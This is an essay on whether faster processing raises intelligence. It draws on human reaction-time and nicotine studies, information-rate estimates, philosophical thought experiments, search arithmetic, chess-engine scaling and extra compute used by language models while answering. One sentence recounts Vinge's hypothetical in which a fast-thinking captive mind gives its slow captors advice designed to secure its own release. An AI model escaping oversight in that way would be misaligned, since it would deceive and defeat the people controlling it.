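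An earlier study, *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), found the opposite. People scored higher on a difficult pattern-completion test in a session with smoking than in one without. But the participants knew whether they had smoked, and regular smokers can do worse when they go without nicotine. In *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (1995), the same group added a sham-smoking condition and found that a cigarette with 0.8 milligrams of nicotine shortened inspection time. This strengthens the evidence that nicotine makes people faster, but the experiment did not test whether nicotine makes them more intelligent.

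Nicotine also changes more than speed. In *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults*, nasal sprays containing 1 or 2 milligrams of nicotine improved the performance of people who had done worst on a placebo and impaired the performance of those who had done best. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* reports a Danish study by Signe Vangkilde in which non-smokers processed about 55 visual items per second with nicotine in their blood and 70 without it. If nicotine affects attention in ways that sometimes reduce performance, those effects could hide a benefit of faster processing.

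Researchers have also tested the effects of speed training. In 2002, Karlene Ball and colleagues published results from the ACTIVE trial, in which they randomly assigned 2,832 Americans aged 65 or older to training in speed, reasoning or memory, or to no training. The speed group practised identifying and locating objects shown for shorter and shorter times. Most of them became much faster at such tasks, but their reasoning and memory did not improve compared with people who had no training. This trial was far larger than the nicotine experiment, but practice may have taught people to spread their attention more effectively without making their neurons or the rest of their thinking any faster.

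### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour is extremely slow compared with the brain's capacity. They measure it in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits distinguish about a thousand. A good typist produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. English words have about five letters, and because the next letter is often easy to guess, each adds only about one bit on average:

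2 words per second × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

They found comparable rates in many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Pressing the right key in a choice task | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
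| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising an object | 30 to 50 |

The typical figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some of these rates are three to five times higher. Even so, they are tiny compared with what the senses receive. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit 270 bits per second, so the 6 million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Behaviour uses roughly a hundred-millionth of that capacity.

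They do not think poor-quality neurons explain the difference. A neuron conveys about 2 bits with each spike, so a typical cell in the cortex, firing a few times per second, transmits information at about the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. The brain also has enough neurons. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000, and a fruit fly can navigate, fight and court a mate with fewer than 200,000. They estimate that the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies.

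Zheng and Meister instead emphasise that people think about one thing at a time. The eye and the visual cortex process many parts of a scene in parallel, but a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one after another, and someone at a party can follow only one conversation. They suggest that this limit may go back to early animals, which used their brains mainly to choose where to move next. An animal can be in only one place at a time, so early animals gained little from pursuing several plans at once. They acknowledge that nobody has identified the neural circuit that imposes the limit.

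The estimate therefore suggests that architecture explains much of the brain's slowness, but it doesn't rule out a role for neuron speed. At 10 bits per second, each bit takes 100 milliseconds, enough for about 20 neural steps of 5 milliseconds. If those steps must happen in order, neurons twice as fast would double the rate without any change in architecture. A brain that could follow ten lines of thought at once might gain more with the same neurons.

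Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports an objection to Zheng and Meister's estimate. Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. The objection is reasonable, because Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to a task, so typing a letter with a slightly different finger movement, for example, adds nothing to their estimate.

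Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, defends the low figure as a measure of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times per second, while the spinal cord, muscles and sense of touch handle the details of each turn. Jiang also points out that all existing measurements come from behaviour produced through an ordinary body. They therefore can't show whether plans or meanings form faster in the brain than people can express them.

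Bits per second also do not measure how difficult a thought is. A mathematician who spends a month deciding whether a conjecture is true and answers "yes" has produced one bit, a tenth of what a typist produces every second. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how quickly people choose and act than of how hard a problem they can solve.

### Why small differences cannot predict a thousandfold change

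In the four-choice version of Borter and colleagues' task, the standard deviation of reaction times was 67 milliseconds, or 17% of the average. The longest average was only 2.7 times the shortest. This range is too narrow to show what would happen if a mind ran a thousand times faster.

A weak correlation in a narrow range can hide a large effect. Suppose that intelligence equals *b* times speed plus other independent influences. If speed has a standard deviation of σ and the other influences have one of ω, then

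*r*² = *b*²σ²/(*b*²σ² + ω²).

A correlation of 0.3 means that speed accounts for 9% of the variation. If the standard deviation of speed were four times as large and everything else stayed the same, the variance due to speed, *b*²σ², would be 16 times as large, and the correlation would rise to about 0.78. A given change in speed would still have the same effect as before.

The human trend also cannot be extended to much faster processing. If the correlation of 0.42 were entirely causal, a person 17% faster would score about 6 IQ points higher. A thousandfold increase in speed equals about 44 successive 17% increases, which would add more than 270 points. Such a score would have no clear meaning, because only about one person in a billion should score above 190. The benefit might also level off long before a thousandfold increase, for instance if working memory became the main limit.

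People who respond quickly may also have larger dendrites, clearer signals or steadier attention. A brain copied into electronics and run a thousand times faster would have the same connections and working memory as the original, but would take a thousand times as many steps each second. A four-minute part of Borter and colleagues' reasoning test would give it the equivalent of 67 hours to think. Their results suggest that people still differ in reasoning when time pressure matters less, so more time might not be enough to solve every question. But removing the pressure of a four-minute limit is a much smaller change than giving someone several days.

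## Theoretical arguments on what a faster mind could do

People differ too little in mental speed to show what a thousandfold speed-up would do, so philosophers and computer scientists have studied the question with thought experiments and the mathematics of search.

### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently expects not, though he adds that the result might differ if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. He uses the example to separate "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would require more than speed. Bostrom later drew a similar distinction between speed and quality superintelligence.

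Vinge thought that even the weak kind of superhuman mind, which is only faster than ours, could achieve a lot. He imagines a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given a few years, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the captors that would also lead to the prisoner's release. Three years of the prisoner's planning would take about 95 seconds of the captors' time.

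Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses the example of a faster dog to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He says the dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and concludes that speed alone does not bring intelligence. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh, an AI researcher, nevertheless expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and he says faster computers let AI systems learn from more data.

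He also points out that people need years of experience and training, and doubts that a higher clock rate can replace them. Whether it can depends on the kind of experience. At a millionfold speed-up, a machine could do twenty years of study in about ten minutes if all the material were already in its memory, but it would still need twenty years to gain twenty years' experience of growing crops, because the crops would not grow any faster.

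Let *S*(*A*, *t*) be the set of problems that a mind with architecture *A* can solve in *t* steps. Running the mind *k* times faster lets it solve the problems in *S*(*A*, *kt*) in the same time. This set may be larger than *S*(*A*, *t*), but it always lies within *S*(*A*, ∞), the problems the mind could solve with unlimited steps. In his dog example, Vinge claims that problems requiring human insight lie outside *S*(dog, ∞). If he is right, some differences in architecture are too large for any increase in speed to make up.

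A faster dog would still find its way round a fence sooner. The example also doesn't show how far people are from their own limit. A dog may come close to its limit within an ordinary lifetime, while people can write down their results and build on them for centuries. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that speed multiplies only what an architecture can already do. If a dog has no ability at chess, thinking a million times faster would not give it any, but a human beginner has some ability for speed to multiply.

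Vinge's premise that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight rests on intuition, because nobody has tried it. Comparisons between species give the premise some support. Signals pass between neighbouring cortical cells no faster in people than in rats, so the speed of these signals cannot be what makes people more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes the same point about dogs, describing humans as "not faster but more intelligent". These comparisons suggest that speed alone would probably do little to expand what a dog can understand, but they are much weaker evidence about what a mind can finish before a deadline.

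### Answers that arrive too late

On the opposing side, Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is changing around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. A mind only needs to be fast relative to its surroundings. If everything that mattered to a mind happened a hundred times more slowly, the mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. In our world, a mind slowed that much would need 40 seconds to react to a tennis serve that a player returns in 0.4 seconds.

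The philosopher John Searle held that running a program could never be enough to give a machine a mind. In reply, Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, because a decision that takes it half a second takes the slow one nearly six days. Dennett writes that we might reasonably call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

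He argues similarly that a machine that does one thing at a time can in principle compute anything that a parallel machine can. But it might take far too long to do tasks such as recognising patterns and searching memory, even if its signals travelled microscopic distances at the speed of light. In the same way, the right program for a missile shield would not serve its purpose if it ran a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

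Unlike Kurzweil, Dennett suspected that only living brains could be fast enough to control behaviour as clever as a person's. He reasoned that each neuron might compute with its own molecules, which are so small and fast that no chip could simulate them in real time. He called this speculative and reported an objection from the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás. The molecules' results would have to diffuse slowly through the cell before they could affect a spike, and this delay would cancel the time saved by the molecules' small size.

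Dennett's examples show what a mind loses by being too slow for its surroundings, but not what it gains by being faster than they require. A player who worked out the path of a serve in a microsecond would still have to wait for the ball. But some deadlines are much longer, such as two hours in a chess game, a few weeks in an epidemic or forty years in a career. A faster mind may be able to solve problems that take people longer than the time available. Speed is therefore part of intelligence if intelligence includes what a mind can achieve before a deadline.

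### Speeding up the mind or its surroundings

Hutter, an AI theorist, examines relative speed more systematically. He considers an agent that receives information from an environment and acts on it, and asks what happens when the agent, the environment, or both run faster.

| What runs faster | What changes for the agent | Effect on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | nothing, unless it can see an outside clock | the same decisions, sooner by that clock |
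| Agent only | more time to think about each observation, with longer waits for new ones | better reasoned, but less informed per unit of its own time |
| Environment only | more information before each action, with less time to think about it | better informed, but less reasoned |

Hutter compares a slow environment to colleagues who take a long time to reply. Speeding them up would help until their answers arrived faster than anyone could use them. He thinks there may also be a limit, though a less clear one, to what an agent can do with a fixed amount of information when only the agent is sped up.

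A faster mind gains most where it already has the information it needs but hasn't yet worked out what follows from it. Mathematical proof is an extreme case, because the axioms already contain everything a proof needs. In other cases, missing information sets an exact limit on what thinking can achieve. For example, someone who has seen 100 tosses of a coin can estimate its chance of landing heads with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Thinking about those tosses for a million times longer does not reduce the error, because reducing it requires more tosses.

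The same analysis leads Hutter to separate a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. He quotes an argument from Yudkowsky for the first kind. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves computer minds. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

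2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. Physics would almost certainly stop the process earlier, but the increase could still be enormous.

Hutter imagines a society of simulated people whose world speeds up along with them. They would notice no change in themselves, and if they could see outside, people there would seem slower to them but no less intelligent. To outside observers, events in the simulation would become too fast to follow and eventually look like noise. If the extra computing power were used to simulate more people instead, no individual would become faster or cleverer, although the society as a whole might make discoveries sooner. Computing speed could therefore grow explosively without anyone inside or outside the simulation seeing a similar growth in intelligence.

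Whether more computing power produces better decisions depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms give better answers the longer they run, but on realistic learning problems many stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. The task can also impose a limit. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and extra speed can't improve on perfect play. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching every game to the end would take far more computation than anyone can perform, so extra speed keeps helping. Hutter expects the real world to be much richer than chess, and he doubts that people are already close to the best possible performance in it, though he can't rule it out.

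### The arithmetic of a millionfold speed-up

If a mind gained Kurzweil's full millionfold speed advantage but was otherwise unchanged, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds, and a forty-year career would take about 21 minutes. If intelligence means how quickly a mind reaches an answer, its intelligence would also increase a millionfold, provided it never had to wait for anything else.

The gain is usually smaller if intelligence means how large a problem a mind can solve before a deadline. Suppose that a problem of size *n* takes *T*(*n*) steps and that the mind can only just finish it in time. At *k* times the speed, it can finish a problem of size *m*, where

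*T*(*m*) = *k* × *T*(*n*).

If the number of steps grows with the cube of the size, then *m* = *k*^(1/3) × *n*. For *k* = 1,000,000 this is 100*n*, so the mind can solve a problem 100 times larger. In a search with *b* options at each step, looking *n* steps ahead means checking *b*ⁿ sequences. Then

*m* = *n* + log *k*/log *b*,

which adds about 20 steps when *b* is 2 and 6 steps when *b* is 10.

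| How the work grows | Example | Gain from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | reading a text | a million times larger |
| With the square of size | comparing every pair of items in a list | 1,000 times larger |
| With the cube of size | solving linear equations by the standard method | 100 times larger |
| Doubling with each step | search with two options per step | 20 steps deeper |
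| Tenfold with each step | search with ten options per step | 6 steps deeper |
| With the number of possible orders | trying every order for a list of jobs | from 15 jobs to 19 |

Looking 20 steps further ahead might transform a mind's play in a simple game if it could previously look only 10 ahead, but it would hardly help with a problem 1,000 steps long. Walsh emphasises that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. He adds that no speed helps with undecidable problems, which no general procedure can solve. A better architecture would not help with those either, so they are not a limitation specific to speed.

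### How better heuristics change the figures

These figures assume the mind tries every option. People rarely do, because they use heuristics (rules of thumb) to choose which options to examine. Suppose a mind can check a trillion (10¹²) sequences before its deadline. With ten options per step, it can look 12 steps ahead, or 18 if it becomes a million times faster. A heuristic that reliably narrows the ten options to the best two would let it look about 40 steps ahead at its original speed. To look that far without the heuristic, it would have to run 10²⁸ times faster.

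A mind that judges well also gains more from running faster. When the heuristic leaves two options per step, a millionfold speed-up lets the mind see 20 steps further ahead instead of 6, so a mind with both the heuristic and the speed-up would see 60 steps ahead.

Recognising a useful intermediate goal can shorten a search as much as faster thinking can. With ten options per step, a 12-step search covers a trillion sequences. If a mind sees that every solution must pass through a particular position after six steps, it can search for a route to that position and then a route onward. Each of these searches covers a million sequences, so the total is two million, which is 500,000 times fewer than the full search.

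Real heuristics make mistakes, and extra speed can partly compensate for them. If the two options a heuristic ranks highest include the right one 98% of the time, the chance of never discarding the right one over 40 steps is only about 45%. A mind a million times faster could keep three options at each step and still look about 38 steps ahead. If the third option raised the 98% to 99.5%, the chance of keeping the right option at all 38 steps would be about 83%.

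For some problems, a heuristic makes the work grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. The number of possible routes between cities increases so quickly that checking them all soon becomes impossible, but simple methods often find a fairly short route with much less work. If the work of finding a good approximation grows with the cube of the number of cities, a mind running a million times faster can handle 100 times as many cities in the same time. Walsh agrees that much of AI relies on heuristics and that the worst case is often not the usual one. But he maintains that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman mind could not solve some problems approximately.

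### A thousand years of Einstein

Scientific discovery is a harder case because nobody knows how difficult it is to find a new theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Pinker disagreed about this in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange published on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson imagines a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that knows the physics of 1904 and runs a thousand times faster than the original. It would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak.

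Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time needed to find a true one. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about 10 bits longer in the same time. A blind search for a theory that takes 200 bits to describe would still be infeasible.

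Aaronson objected that his simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because the copy would already have all of Einstein's shortcuts. This is a good answer to Pinker's calculation, which applies to a mind without such shortcuts. Pinker is still right that scientific progress depends on the quality of the search, which in Aaronson's example stays at Einstein's level while only the speed changes.

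Einstein's shortcuts may not have kept working for a thousand years. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022), a post on a physics blog, notes that he spent his last decades looking for a unified theory of physics and, as far as the blogger knows, made no useful progress. The post argues that genius in physics comes from a match between one person's background, interests and temperament and the problems of the time. It attributes Einstein's lack of progress to following his own approach into a dead end, not to age. A simulated community that kept producing new scientists would be more likely to make progress for a thousand years.

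Aaronson acknowledges that a thousand more years might have added little, but calls this "a radical, non-obvious position". In a comment on his post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis agrees that a sped-up Einstein might have finished the 1905 papers within a day and general relativity within a week, but doubts that anyone can say how much would have followed. He suggests speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, and says the likely result is thousands of mediocre papers. This human version of Vinge's dog is more troubling than the original because such a scientist might have had as high an IQ as Einstein.

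Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argues that the physics behind special relativity was already available in 1862, 43 years before Einstein published the theory. That may overstate the avoidable delay, because later experiments helped persuade physicists that the older theory had problems. But if physicists spent even half of those years with the evidence in hand, not yet having worked out what it implied, faster thinking could have saved decades.

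A machine that thought a thousand times faster than Einstein would also have got through his thirty fruitless years in 11 days. It could then have been restarted from an earlier copy and given different interests, but this helps only if someone recognises that the work is going nowhere, and Einstein never did.

### Can enough time replace a better mind?

According to the universality argument, a person with pencil and paper can do the work of a universal computer, one that can run any program. If a better mind's thinking is a computation, a person with enough time and paper could therefore reproduce it.

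By this argument, a dog might be a poor guide to the human case because it cannot learn to follow arbitrary written rules, so no amount of time would turn it into a universal computer. A person already is one, apart from fatigue, mistakes and a limited lifespan.

If a brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and a person can work out one per second by hand, reproducing one second of brain activity would take about 3 million years. A person sped up a millionfold would still need about three years. Writing down the connection strengths, at 1,000 per page, would fill 100 billion pages before the calculation began. Dennett's point about the beer cans applies here too, since an answer that exists in principle may come far too late to use.

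A second objection comes from Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. His answers look fluent, but he understands none of them. By the same argument, someone who reproduced a better mind's reasoning by hand would not understand it. A defender could say that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and notes. In that case, the person would be hardware for a better mind but would not have become one.

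The argument also assumes that the person has the better mind's program. Without it, they would have to find it. Trying every possible program would be another exponential search, in which a millionfold speed-up would let them search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time, the equivalent of two or three typed letters. Finding the program in a reasonable time would take insight, which the extra time was supposed to replace.

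In another version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge writes that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running a million times faster than a human's would get through 3,000 years of thought in about 26 hours. External notes could store far more than the mind itself, but the mind would still have to read them and hold the relevant parts together in working memory.

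The most promising way around these objections is for the fast mind to design a better mind, which Bostrom suggests, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*. Vinge's remark about the rewired dog allows for the same possibility. Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own intelligence. People improve at a particular skill much more easily than they improve at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

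He also warns that improvements may shrink. If the first redesign makes a mind half as good again, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its ability relative to the original approaches

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

A faster mind would get close to this limit sooner but could never pass it. If every redesign instead multiplied the mind's ability by 1.5, ten redesigns would make it about 58 times as capable, and a faster mind would get there sooner. Walsh thinks shrinking gains are more likely because AI systems up to 2016 had often improved quickly at first and then slowed down, but none of those systems was redesigning itself.

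## Experiments with machines that vary computing time, design and knowledge

Researchers can easily run the same computer program at different speeds, which they cannot do with a brain. They can also give two different programs the same computer and the same time. Most such experiments change the total amount of computation, and only a few change how fast a single processor works.

### The knowledge principle and the bitter lesson

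By the 1980s many AI researchers believed that intelligence depended mainly on knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to develop expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hundreds of rules supplied by specialists such as doctors and chemists. Douglas Lenat was directing Cyc, an attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed the knowledge principle, which holds that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. They added that in unexpected situations it must also fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. On this view, a faster processor would produce a program's answers sooner but would not correct errors caused by missing knowledge.

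In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that general methods that use more computation eventually work much better, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own understanding of a subject into a program often get better results at first, but a few years later a simpler program with far more computation outperforms theirs.

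The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton objects to people writing knowledge in by hand, and the general methods he favours are search and learning. A language model trained on trillions of words contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, so it satisfies the knowledge principle, but it acquired that knowledge through computation. How much slow neurons limit intelligence depends on how far quick thinking at the moment of answering can replace knowledge acquired earlier.

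Sutton's evidence also concerns total computation, which has grown mainly through parallelism since clock rates levelled off. The success of his general methods is therefore weak evidence about the value of faster switching.

### What more computation buys in chess

Chess has the longest record of such experiments, and its ratings make them easy to compare. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of

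1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 means ten points for every one that the opponent scores. Grandmasters usually have ratings of about 2,500 or more, and Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest that any person has reached.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 points per doubling, which is enough to score 60% against an opponent with half the computing power. For Go, a board game with many more possible moves, the gain per tenfold increase was almost the same, at 246 points. Each equal gain in rating therefore requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, as the mathematics of search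 would suggest.

The average combines very different results for weak and strong play. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, the leading chess program (or engine) of 2016, played against copies of itself with half the computation. The experiment then kept halving the amount, for twelve halvings in all. Each row of the table has a sixteenth of the computation of the row above.

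| Positions examined per move | Rating | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold increase in computing time gained the weakest version nine times as many points as it gained versions near the top. Results for single halvings were erratic, partly because some matches had only 100 games, but overall the gains clearly shrank as the program got stronger.

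Some of the flattening comes from chess itself. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek explains that when two engines make only about one mistake per thousand moves, nearly all their games end in draws, so the results barely show which is better. From his own tests he expects a ceiling near 4,000 points on his scale, and he thinks the ceiling on a standard rating list is below 4,000. Stockfish had already reached 3,652 on that list in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Small gains at the top of this scale may therefore reflect how nearly solved chess is more than the value of thinking longer. The curve could stay steep for much longer in mathematics or engineering, where nobody is close to perfect.

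### Old and new engines on equal hardware

Changing the program while keeping the same computer has equally large effects. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by the person who ran the Stockfish 8 experiment, describes one such test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation (five doublings) to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster (three doublings) at running Stockfish. The paper attributes 50 to 70% of the progress in rating points to better algorithms. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

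This seems to contradict Thompson and colleagues, who find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. But in their historical data, newer programs nearly always ran on more powerful computers, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of better programs to computing power. The direct test separates the two effects, so it is the better guide to how much each contributed, at least for recent engines.

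The separation is still incomplete, because better hardware helps programmers write better programs. Stockfish's developers test each small change in thousands of games, which would take too long on a slow computer. Thorsten Czub points out in the same forum thread that larger memories also made new methods possible, such as storing positions the engine has already examined.

Much of the improvement comes from examining fewer moves. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, counts the positions that each version examines in order to search to a given depth from the start of a game. At depth 30, Stockfish 10 examines 135 million positions and Stockfish 17 only 6.3 million. If the number of positions is *b*ⁿ for a search *n* steps deep, then

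*b* = 135,000,000^(1/30) ≈ 1.87 for Stockfish 10,

*b* = 6,300,000^(1/30) ≈ 1.68 for Stockfish 17.

A 10% reduction in the number of options per step thus saves a factor of 21 at depth 30 and about 338 at depth 49. These counts overstate the advantage, since an engine that skips more moves will sometimes skip a good one. But they show, in a working program, that a better heuristic can substitute for a much faster processor.

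The wiki also reports that Stockfish 14 needs six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in games where each side has about ten seconds, and about 16 times as long in games of about a minute. The second figure seems to be an extrapolation, because Stockfish 14 was still losing with eight times as long, the most in the published results. Even so, the weaker design needs a larger advantage in speed when both sides have longer to think. Kominek's tests suggest the same pattern for engines that examine few positions, where one doubling was worth at most 100 points to an early version of Stockfish and up to 319 to Stockfish 16.

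### Replacing search with training

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, departed much further from the usual design. Its neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who will win. The network learned from games that AlphaZero played against itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish with one minute per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its rating also rose more than Stockfish's when both had more time per move.

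The match shows that good judgement can replace a search almost 900 times larger, but not that AlphaZero used less computation. Its network does a great deal of arithmetic for each position, and it ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. Training took far more computation, with 5,000 such chips generating the games. At that scale, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which would have taken more than two years on a single chip.

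In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He varied both the amount of training and the number of positions examined per move to measure how training and search trade off. On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move. More training can therefore reduce total computation for a program that plays often, because it trains only once but must search before every move.

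Jones also found that a program needed about seven times as much training for perfect play each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that rate continued, a million times as much training would extend perfect play by only seven sizes, from 9 × 9 to 16 × 16. On a board of a given size, a program with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones compares this with a lottery in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern is not limited to Hex.

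Training can even remove the need to search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 270 million weights that Google DeepMind trained on 10 million chess games annotated by Stockfish. The network evaluates the moves available in the current position without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, though it did worse against other programs. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and the network stored the results in a form it could apply to new positions.

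*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The network can choose a move in a single pass. Each layer involves about six rounds of multiplication and addition that must be done in order, so a pass takes about 90 serial steps, close to the hundred or so that a brain can fit into half a second. Strong play therefore does not require the millions of serial steps of an ordinary search, provided that the connections already hold enough knowledge, as Feldman argued for the brain. The paper gives only modest direct evidence of the network's strength. The network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100, but someone well short of grandmaster level could have done the same.

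Adding a little search to this knowledge greatly improves play. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* measured an earlier Leela network at just over 2,200 points when it examined one position per move, and at about 3,000 when it examined 100. Beyond 10,000 positions, its rating almost stopped rising. Stockfish 13 needed somewhat under 100,000 positions per move to match a top human player. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine that many in half a millisecond, but it needed minutes per move to play at about the same level.

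### Faster processors or more processors

In a chess program, doubling the time for each move has the same effect as doubling the speed of every part of the computer. Adding a second processor also doubles the available computation but leaves the number of serial steps per move unchanged. Comparing the two shows what faster switching adds beyond the extra computation.

The Stockfish developers made this comparison with eight processor threads. In games of about a minute per side, *Useful data* reports these gains over a single thread with the normal time:

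| Change | Gain in rating |
|---|---|
| One thread with eight times as long | 218 points |
| Eight threads with the normal time | 179 points |

More threads gave 82% of the benefit of a faster thread. In shorter games, a single thread given eight times as long beat eight threads by 66 points. The difference was much smaller in the forum discussion *Stockfish 8*, where one thread with double the time scored 51% against two threads over 3,000 games.

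Stockfish loses more efficiency as it runs more threads, because the threads sometimes examine the same positions or follow lines that another thread has already shown to be bad. With 64 threads, it had to examine about twice as many positions as a single thread did to play equally well, so the 64 threads were worth about 32. The developers expect a smaller loss in long tournament games.

Chess search is unusually easy to divide among processors because an engine can explore different moves separately, so other tasks may gain less from extra processors. But chess is also a standard example of thinking ahead, one of the activities that slow neurons supposedly handicap most, and even in chess, using many slow processors can provide most of the benefit of a faster one.

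### Language models with more time to think

Language models can also use more computation on one problem, either by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making several attempts. A longer chain adds serial steps, while separate attempts can run at the same time. Both count toward the thinking budget, which is the computation a trained model may use before it answers.

In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues directly lengthened the chain of reasoning of their model, s1. Whenever it was about to stop, they blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. After this had been done about six times, the score stopped improving, and the model sometimes began to repeat itself.

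OpenAI's o3 scored higher when it made more separate attempts at each puzzle. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, ran an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, where the task is to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times the computation. The gain was roughly five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation.

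More attempts can only help if at least some of them succeed. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the system can recognise a correct answer, the chance of solving the problem in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts will solve it 63% of the time, but if the chance is one in a million, they will solve it only about once in ten thousand times. Charlie Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, giving it more computation to answer could help more than using a model 14 times the size. On the hardest problems, using the computation to train a larger model worked better. These results resemble Vinge's thought experiment about the fast-thinking dog, except that researchers can measure where the extra time stops helping.

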